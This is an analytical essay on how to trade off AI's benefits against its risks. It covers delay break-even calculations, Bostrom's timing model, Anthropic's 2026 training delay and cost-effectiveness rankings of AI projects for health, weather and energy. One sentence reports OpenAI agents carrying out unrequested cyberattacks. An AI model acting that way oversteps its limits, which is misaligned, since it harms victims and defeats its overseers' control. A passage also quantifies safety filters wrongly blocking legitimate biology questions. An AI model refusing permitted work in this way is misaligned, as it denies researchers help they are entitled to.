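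The importance of these benefits is personal for Amodei, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei also thinks people need something to hope for. In 2024 he argued that fear alone doesn't motivate people enough to put aside their quarrels. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he added that supporters of faster AI and advocates of AI safety had both failed to offer an inspiring goal. If he is right, that is a reason to describe the benefits and aim for them, but not to build AI faster. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he admits that such companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits.

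### The case for preventing harm first

A cure that arrives a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but extinction would permanently end every benefit. Humanity could recover from a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack on several power grids, but the public might then reject useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Something similar happened in the Philippines, where many people lost confidence in vaccines generally after safety concerns about the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia.

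Amodei gives a different reason for talking mostly about risks. He thinks market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he does, while people's choices can greatly change the risks. If he is right, one more researcher may achieve more by working on safety than on a profitable drug, even if both are equally important.

This argument supports putting safety ahead of benefits that companies will pay for anyway, such as profitable psoriasis pills. But it doesn't apply to neglected benefits such as tuberculosis vaccines, where even a promising candidate can wait years for funding.

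### How much safety would justify a year's delay?

Suppose advanced AI would avert 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the total. Delaying it by a year would then cost 10 million lives. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by:

10 million / 8.2 billion = 0.12 percentage points

Reducing the risk from 5% to 4.88% would be enough. The table changes one assumption at a time.

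| Assumption | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI averts 10 million deaths a year | 0.12 |
| There is only a 50% chance that it does | 0.06 |
| AI ends only deaths from malaria and tuberculosis (1.8 million a year) | 0.02 |
| AI ends all deaths (62 million a year) | 0.76 |
| Those saved live 10 more years on average, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.03 |
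| 100 billion future people count as well as those now alive | 0.01 |

All of these figures are below one percentage point, so a year's delay is easy to justify for anyone who thinks the risk is substantial and that a year of safety work would noticeably reduce it. If the risk is 10%, the delay only has to remove about one-eightieth of it. But if the risk is 0.1%, a year's delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk completely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is, which nobody can measure. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, though he wasn't referring only to extinction.

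Doubts about the benefits also lower the break-even figure, because a year's delay in AI wouldn't postpone every benefit by a year. If a drug would have waited two years for someone to fund its trial, discovering it a year later might not delay the trial at all, provided the funder was already looking for a candidate. Nor would a new AI model stop gunmen from attacking polio vaccinators in Pakistan.

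A delay can also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the risk is 20% if a careful company builds the most powerful AI first and 40% if a careless rival does. The careful company waits a year and cuts its own risk to 19%, but the delay gives the rival a 10% chance of overtaking it. The overall risk rises to 21.1%. This is why many people who want a slowdown want all the leading companies to slow down together.

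### Counting future people

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the galaxies nearest to our own. Even if they were ordinary biological people, each second of delay would mean tens of trillions fewer potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of such a permanent loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

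At that rate, a one-year delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by one in a billion, about a million times less than the 0.12 points for people now alive. This conclusion assumes it is a loss when someone never comes into existence. Many philosophers reject this because nobody suffers the loss. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should value speed as well as safety, because those people will benefit only if progress comes within their lifetimes.

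Waiting can also be dangerous for future people. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, or roughly 0.03% a year. If safe, powerful AI would remove that risk, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. With this risk counted, the threshold for future people is not far from the one for people now alive. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these two dangers against each other and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. But AI could also make engineered pandemics more likely, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

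### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately considers only existing people. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky heart surgery. The patient might die during the operation, but would die of the disease without it.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today and would live for about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

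(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A higher life expectancy doesn't make a gamble acceptable. As Bostrom acknowledges, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The 97% figure also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, when the more realistic choice is how long to wait. For that he derives a formula:

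best wait in years = ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)) / r

Here p is the risk of extinction if people launch superintelligence today, r is how fast safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the answer is negative, existing people do best by launching immediately. The table gives the results for several values of p and r.

| Risk today | Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year | 50% each year | 90% each year |
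|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

When safety work is quick, people don't need to wait long. When it is slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is very high.

The short waits depend heavily on a questionable simplification. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure is 62 million, or 0.76% of the population, because most people are not yet old. His model overstates deaths during a short delay about threefold. With realistic death rates, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is roughly ten years, rather than the eight months his model gives.

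In later versions of the model, Bostrom adds complications, most importantly that safety work probably speeds up once a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it. A few months' pause at that point could be worth more than the same pause earlier. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some of his scenarios existing people do best if development speeds up first and pauses later.

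In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. The label is partly fair, since some of the paper's scenarios favour faster development, but Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In an online preface, he says he had also planned to analyse the timing for future people but set that aside because the paper was getting too long. One reader predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the narrow view, which leaves out future people, is the whole truth, and that he was examining one part of a complicated ethical question at a time.

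He also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour shorter delays. This seriously challenges comfortable people who call for patience, but the argument depends on the benefits reaching the poor quickly, which even Amodei expects to happen only in part. People who can't get tuberculosis drugs today have little reason to expect prompt access to a cure for ageing.

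### When the two goals compete

Pursuing these benefits conflicts with preventing harm mainly over how fast companies should build more capable general AI. Slowing that work would do little to reduce the benefits of tools that already exist. The IEA's estimate of the emissions AI could avoid counts only existing tools, which companies could keep installing even if nobody trained another large model. Clinics could also keep using AI to read chest X-rays, and farmers would still get monsoon forecasts.

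A slowdown would do more harm where progress depends on discoveries that today's AI can't make. If stronger AI agents would have found a good target for an ALS drug in 2028, a two-year delay might well mean two more years of deaths. These losses are real but hard to count because nobody knows which discoveries stronger AI would make.

The two goals can also compete for people and money. A machine-learning researcher can work on making models more capable or on making them safer, though a vaccinator in Chad doesn't face that choice. A donor with $10 million has to choose between funding AI safety and buying mosquito nets.

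Some projects serve both goals. Systems that detect outbreaks early help against both natural diseases and deliberate attacks, and better security for power grids makes it safer for utilities to adopt AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They presented the option of buying time as a way to realise AI's potential.

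### Specialised tools or general AI?

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. This idea is now usually called differential technology development. In a 2022 paper, Sandbrink and colleagues suggested favouring technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. For example, a broad vaccine developed before a pandemic is a defence, and solar power replaces coal.

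The order of inventions can matter even if people eventually make all of them. Suppose a new laboratory method makes it easier to create dangerous viruses, and a vaccine that protects against most of those viruses is five years away. Delaying the method by five years would avoid the period when people had the method but not the vaccine, though it would also delay any cures the method made possible. But predicting what a technology will do is hard, and one country can't easily delay a method that researchers elsewhere are free to publish.

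The physicist Anthony Aguirre applied similar thinking to AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that people should build powerful tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on their own. AlphaFold fits this proposal because it has helped thousands of biologists but can do little besides predict the structures of molecules. Most of the best-measured benefits so far also come from specialised systems, such as those that control cooling in buildings or detect tuberculosis on X-rays.

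The main objection to giving up general AI is that general systems now do much of the scientific work, such as planning protein experiments and searching for solar-cell materials. They also write the code researchers use to build specialised models. But little of this work has led to a product yet, so giving up general AI would lose little of the benefit measured so far, though it might lose most of the benefit Amodei forecasts.

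A compromise would be to keep today's general models and delay much stronger ones while specialised tools improve. Medical progress would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom imagines a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for safer superintelligence with less risk of dying than they face over 10 years today. He thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely to come quickly, partly because clinical trials take time.

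### Biology that can also do harm

Specialised tools aren't automatically safe. A model that helps explain how a virus infects cells can help researchers design a vaccine, but it might also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Bostrom lists the spread of bioweapons among the dangers that specialised AI could bring before superintelligence exists.

Developers can reduce this danger by leaving some data out of a model's training. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the living world, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model does poorly on those viruses, as its developers intended, so it is also less useful for designing vaccines against them.

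Companies also use filters to block dangerous questions, but these can block far more legitimate questions than dangerous ones. Suppose people ask a model a million questions about biology, and 10 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches nine of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 legitimate questions. That could still be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to an epidemic, but a scientist the filter keeps interrupting might stop using the model.

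Giving approved researchers wider access would reduce how much safeguards hinder their work. OpenAI announced such a programme for life scientists in 2025. A small laboratory in Ghana that studies diseases companies neglect may find it harder than a large university to prove who its staff are and show that it is secure. Public funders could help by checking such laboratories once on behalf of all the AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order can also screen orders and customers, which affects most researchers very little because it does not restrict their reading or analysis.

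### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed its AI development. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next generation of AI. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

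Amodei said Anthropic needed time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

He had explained his broader reasons in September. AI was speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

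Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. The criticism is fair, because the case for continuing depends on that claim.

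The delay probably slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, including work on better training methods.

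If AI's benefits also arrived two and a half days later, and AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about 70,000 more people would die because of the delay. The delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.0008 percentage points, or about one in 120,000. Better security and 100 more people working on alignment could plausibly reduce the risk by that much, but nobody can measure such a small change. What Anthropic's staff achieve in those weeks probably matters more than the few days' delay.

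Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. This could have a larger effect because the waits add up over several generations of models. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

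Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, which he thinks would have to last many years to make the risk very small. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, a ten-year delay would lose 100 million lives, and it would have to cut extinction risk by 1.2 percentage points to save as many. If AI would otherwise have ended all deaths, the required cut would be 7.6 points. Someone who expects a 25% chance of extinction could accept the delay in either case, but someone who expects a 1% chance could not, because both cuts are larger than the whole risk.

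Bostrom also warns that a long pause might move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. He sees fewer of these problems when a leading company gives up part of its lead, as Anthropic has done, because such a pause ends when competitors catch up. That also limits how much the pause can improve safety. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so giving up six weeks is a real commercial sacrifice even if it barely slows AI as a whole.

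Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. If these evaluators can see its training plans, they could check whether the delay was real and what the reassigned staff worked on.

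## How should priorities among these uses be set?

A donor with $50 million could pay for malaria vaccine designs, monsoon forecasts or software that speeds up grid connections, but probably not all three. The most common way to compare such options is to score each problem on its scale, tractability and neglectedness.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The method's quantitative version comes from a non-profit that advises people on their careers, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they devote to it. Neglectedness is how little they devote to it now. Multiplied together, the three give the good done by an extra dollar:

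good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Malaria killed 634,000 people in 2025, mostly young children. If each death takes away 60 years of healthy life, and illness adds a little more, the yearly burden is about 40 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. If doubling the $3.55 billion malaria budget removed a fifth of that burden, the extra money would avert 8 million DALYs at about $440 each.

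80,000 Hours turns each factor into a score, with two points for every tenfold difference, so that people can add scores instead of multiplying factors. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on ending factory farming, so factory farming scores about seven points higher on neglectedness.

The result depends on how people define the problem. "Combating malaria" will score better than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Someone with a favourite project can therefore improve its score by defining the problem narrowly. Tractability also tends to matter less than the other two factors. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies only about a hundredfold between most problems, while 80,000 Hours' scores for scale vary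 by a factor of a hundred million.

*Against neglectedness* objects that the method doesn't fit causes where most of the benefit comes at the very end. Guinea worm is a good example, because health workers can stop searching for it only once it is gone everywhere. Decades of past spending make the campaign look crowded, but that spending also brought the benefit within reach.

Anyone who can put numbers on all three factors already knows roughly what an extra dollar achieves, so for a specific project it is simpler to estimate that directly. For an AI project, the estimate also has to include how much sooner the result arrives.

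### A formula for AI projects

value per dollar = B × a × t × p × c / K

- B is the yearly burden, meaning the harm the problem does each year, in DALYs, dollars or tonnes of CO2.
- a is the share avertable, or how much of that harm the finished product would prevent in real use. It depends on delivery as well as on how well the product works.
- t is the years gained, or how much sooner the product arrives.
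- p is the chance that the product works and people adopt it.
- c is the share that would not have happened anyway, or the chance that nobody else would have done the same work at the same time.
- K is the cost.

If the estimate of t already accounts for a competitor who would have finished a year later, adjusting c for that competitor too would count the same rival twice.

The table applies the formula to four projects. Most of the inputs are plausible assumptions, chosen to show how the method works.

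| Input | Malaria vaccine design | Monsoon forecasts | Faster grid studies | Psoriasis drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly burden | 40 million DALYs | $1.9 billion in farm losses | 21 million tonnes of CO2 | 4 million DALYs |
| Share avertable | 20% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Years gained | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
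| Expected benefit | 400,000 DALYs | $143 million | 660,000 tonnes | 16,000 DALYs |
| Cost | $50 million | $20 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Value per dollar spent | $24 | $7.10 | $3.30 | $1 |

The two years gained for the vaccine and the drug are within the range that Insilico's lung drug suggests. The vaccine's chance of success is about half that of a typical drug entering trials, because nobody has designed it yet. The costs exclude trials, which someone would have to pay for no matter when the design was ready.

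The forecasts go to the 38 million Indian farmers who received them in 2025, and each is assumed in the table to lose $50 a year by sowing at the wrong time. The 50% chance of success may be too high, because the Telangana trial found no clear rise in farm profits.

The grid figures are based on the roughly 16 GW of wind and solar farms in PJM's latest group of applications, assuming that a quarter get built, run at 30% of full capacity and replace power that emits half a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour. They exclude the gas plants in the same queue, which faster studies would also help. Those plants could cancel the emissions saving, or add to it if they replaced coal.

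The last row requires a dollar value for each kind of benefit. 80,000 Hours treats a year of healthy life as equal to $3,000 of extra income for the world's poorest 2 billion people, or to $100,000 of world economic output. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. The table uses $3,000 per DALY, assumes $100 per tonne of CO2, and values a dollar equally whoever receives it.

The AI vaccine project ranks first in the table, but delivering existing vaccines may be a better use of the donor's money. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Bill Gates (2025) calculates that Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, has saved lives for a little more than $1,000 each. Other estimates he mentions are below $5,000. If each life saved adds 60 years, that is $19 to $83 per DALY, compared with $125 for the AI vaccine project. Gavi's figure is an average since 2000, and additional money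 may achieve less per dollar. But Gavi will have 25% less money over the next five years, so it probably still has cheap ways to save lives.

### What changes the ranking

In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. In the row on later benefits, the assumed wait is 12 years for the vaccine and the drug, five for the grid projects and two for the forecasts.

| Change | Malaria vaccine | Forecasts | Grid studies | Psoriasis drug |
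|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24 | $7.10 | $3.30 | $1 |
| A tonne of CO2 is worth $1,000 | $24 | $7.10 | $33 | $1 |
| A DALY is worth $500 | $4 | $7.10 | $3.30 | $0.20 |
| A DALY is worth $100,000 | $800 | $7.10 | $3.30 | $32 |
| Later benefits discounted by 10% a year | $7.60 | $5.90 | $2 | $0.30 |
| 80% chance that funding for trials sets the vaccine's pace | $4.80 | $7.10 | $3.30 | $1 |

Grid studies overtake the forecasts if a tonne of CO2 is worth more than about $220, and the vaccine does so above about $730. The psoriasis drug overtakes the forecasts if a DALY is worth more than about $22,000. England's health service has long been willing to pay £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of healthy life, so the drug looks better than the forecasts for Indian farmers at the prices rich countries use for their own patients. That changes if a dollar matters more to someone poor. 80,000 Hours' two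 prices imply that a dollar for the poorest is worth 33 times a dollar of world output. At those prices, the forecasts are worth about $240 per dollar spent, compared with $32 for the drug.

Discounting later benefits puts the forecasts ahead of the vaccine only at rates above about 13% a year. A rate that high would also lower the value of a tonne of CO2, which does most of its damage decades later, an effect the table doesn't include.

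The last row matters most for AI projects, because faster design may gain nothing if trial funding determines how long a project takes. The formula can account for this by multiplying the value by the chance that AI's part of the work is what limits the project's speed. If that chance is below 30% for the malaria vaccine, the forecasts rank higher. The tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E's long wait for phase 3 suggests it could easily be that low. Grid studies have a similar problem, because many projects in PJM that already have connection agreements are waiting for permits and equipment.

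Small differences in the ranking mean little. Suppose each of the six inputs is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the others. Then there is about a 90% chance that the vaccine is really a better investment than the psoriasis drug, but only about a 70% chance that it is better than the forecasts.

### The dispute over Gates's climate memo

Gates published *Three tough truths about climate* on 28 October 2025, shortly before the COP30 climate summit. He argued that climate change is serious but won't end humanity, and that governments should judge climate spending by how much it improves lives rather than by emissions and temperature alone. He wrote that diseases of poverty kill about 8 million people a year, while heat kills about 500,000 and natural disasters directly kill 40,000 to 50,000. He therefore favoured health and farming in poor countries, along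 with research to make clean technologies as cheap as dirty ones.

He argues in part that prosperity protects people from the climate. He cites a University of Chicago study in which projected deaths from climate change fell by more than half once researchers accounted for expected economic growth in poor countries. He also says that India's monsoon messages saved millions of acres of crops. That claim goes well beyond the published evidence, which is mainly surveys about farmers' decisions.

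Several climate scientists replied that Gates had set up a false choice. Zeke Hausfather, in The Climate Brink's *On the Gates climate memo*, points out that the world spent more than $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, nearly all of it in rich and middle-income countries. If the United States cut its solar subsidies, it probably wouldn't send the savings to malaria clinics. Gates answered, in remarks quoted in *Scientists criticize ‘straw man’ arguments in Bill Gates climate memo*, that foreign aid budgets often do force such a choice. "This is a numeric game in a world with very finite resources," he said.

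They are both right, because they are talking about different budgets. Hausfather says that in the poorest countries, adapting to climate change should come before cutting emissions, and that lenders should reconsider their limits on financing natural gas there. The disagreement about aid is therefore smaller than the headlines suggested. In *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, Hulme (2025) went further and agreed with all three of Gates's main points, including that global temperature is a poor target for policy.

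Hausfather's second objection is harder to answer. Current policies would probably lead to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, but the same emissions could cause 3.7°C or more if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Cutting emissions is partly insurance against that risk, so a ranking based on the most likely outcome will undervalue emissions cuts.

At a panel reported in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe described climate change as a hole in the buckets of poverty, hunger and disease, and said that people wrongly picture it as one more bucket to fill after them. The connection is real, but a donor can't use the image to decide how to divide money between limiting climate change and tackling the other problems directly. Kim Cobb of Brown University added that burning fossil fuels is a huge threat to health. Counting the harm from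 air pollution would raise the value of replacing coal well above the $100 per tonne assumed here.

The sharpest exchange was about malaria. Gates said in an interview that he would accept another 0.1°C of warming if it meant ending the disease. Mann (2025), a climate scientist writing in *Nature*, called this a straw man, because warming helps malaria to spread and nobody has explained how to end the disease on a rapidly heating planet. Mann overstates the difficulty, because thirteen countries have eliminated malaria since 2015 while the world was warming. But he is right that no government can trade extra warming for an end to malaria.

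A thought experiment weighing 0.1°C of warming against ending malaria shows how much depends on the dollar value placed on a disability-adjusted life year (DALY). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that a trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 0.1°C corresponds to roughly 220 billion tonnes. At $100 a tonne, that is $22 trillion of damage. Ending malaria would avert 40 million DALYs a year. At $100,000 per DALY, the total benefit would exceed the damage in under six years, but at $3,000 it would take more than 180 years.

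### Who decides now

Companies choose projects mainly by profit, so the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, last in the table above, is the least likely to need a donor. Takeda expects it to earn billions of dollars a year, while farmers who use monsoon forecasts will pay very little for them.

Governments often set priorities for strategic reasons. The *AI for Good Impact Report* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes countries paying for their own AI systems to protect national security and depend less on foreign technology. America's Genesis Mission likewise combines energy research with national security. Governments did not choose the projects in these programmes by comparing DALYs, but the programmes can still produce large benefits abroad, as cheap solar panels did.

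Philanthropies set priorities according to their missions. The largest new one is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year.

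The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The money covers medicine, jobs, community programmes and protection against AI's dangers, and counts partly towards an earlier promise of $25 billion. By December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

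A billion dollars is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion, but it isn't legally a private foundation. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it would have to sell some to spend much more. Owning those shares also gives it a financial interest in the company's success, which could make it harder for the foundation to fund work that might slow the company down.

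The Gates Foundation has fewer assets but spends about $9 billion a year, mostly on health and development. In 2025 it said it would spend $200 billion over 20 years and then close. In January 2026 the foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028.

The AI companies' own science grants are much smaller. Google's charitable arm announced $20 million for scientists using AI in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic began offering researchers up to $20,000 each in free use of its models. Personal fortunes may matter more. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so those seven people will decide how much of that money goes to energy, food or disease.

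Medical research has neglected diseases of the poor before, so it matters how much AI health money goes to them. In 1990 an international commission estimated that only about 5% of the world's health research spending went to the particular problems of developing countries. The OpenAI Foundation's grants show part of how AI health money is being spent now. Its first medical programme was for Alzheimer's disease. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes a second, with more than $125 million for shared scientific data. About a third of that, $40 million, will pay for data on personalised cancer vaccines, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026).

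Those vaccines will reach rich patients first, because a laboratory has to sequence each patient's tumour and make a separate vaccine. Other grants could help more widely. One is for buying and publishing the regulatory files of failed drugs, which could help researchers working on any disease. The foundation has named underfunded diseases that kill many people as a third priority, though its plan for them began with a workshop. If funders published their AI grants by disease, outsiders could compare each disease's share of the money with its share of the total disease burden.

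### Objections to ranking by numbers

Ranking by value per dollar tends to favour people who are easy to reach. Suppose a health ministry has $1 million and can vaccinate city children for $10 each or children in remote villages for $50 each. Ranking by value per dollar would put 100,000 city children ahead of 20,000 village children, even if the village children are poorer and have never seen a nurse. For a disease close to eradication, that ranking may also be wrong, because the disease may be surviving in the remote villages. The ministry could give the worst-off extra weight, but how much weight is a value judgement that cannot be calculated.

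DALYs raise a problem of rights. They count a year lived with a disability as less than a full year, so extending a disabled person's life appears to achieve less than extending someone else's. Many people find that unacceptable. A project with large benefits can also violate people's rights, as Norway's Supreme Court found about the wind farms on Sámi grazing land. Funders can deal with much of this by ruling out projects that violate rights before ranking the rest.

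People affected by a project may also disagree with the weights used to judge it. In 2019 the research group IDinsight asked about 1,800 people in Kenya and Ghana to weigh saving lives against raising incomes. Respondents gave more weight to saving lives, especially those of young children, than GiveWell's staff had, and GiveWell then changed its weights. A funder can also let local groups choose. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 non-profits to use as they see fit, but all of them are in the United States, so the grants give no say to farmers in Bihar or patients in Malawi.

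For some questions, even a rough probability is little more than a guess. An effort to design a malaria vaccine that begins now may gain very little time if AI can design one in a week in 2029, but it may gain years if AI progress stalls. Funders can respond by paying for things that would be useful no matter who designs the vaccine or when, such as trial sites in Africa or better measurements of how the immune system responds to the parasite.

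Another common answer is to spread money across several projects. For a small donor, this mostly lowers the expected benefit, because $10,000 won't exhaust the best opportunity. But it makes sense for a foundation with $167 billion, even one that isn't averse to risk, because the foundation would soon run out of good malaria projects and the next dollar would do more elsewhere.

Small tests can improve the odds much more. Suppose the $50 million vaccine effort begins with a $5 million stage that tests designs in animals, and that one effort in five passes. If every design that would eventually succeed passes, the expected cost falls from $50 million to $14 million with no loss of benefit, and the value per dollar rises from $24 to $86. Animal tests are not that reliable, but even if this one wrongly stopped half of the good designs, the value per dollar would still be $43.

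Testing first is less attractive when a project is cheap and ready to use. With the inputs above, each year of monsoon forecasts brings an expected $48 million in benefits. Delaying the whole service for a year-long trial would lose those benefits to avoid a 50% chance of wasting $20 million. A government could instead start the service in half the districts, chosen at random, and compare their harvests with those in the other half before extending it.
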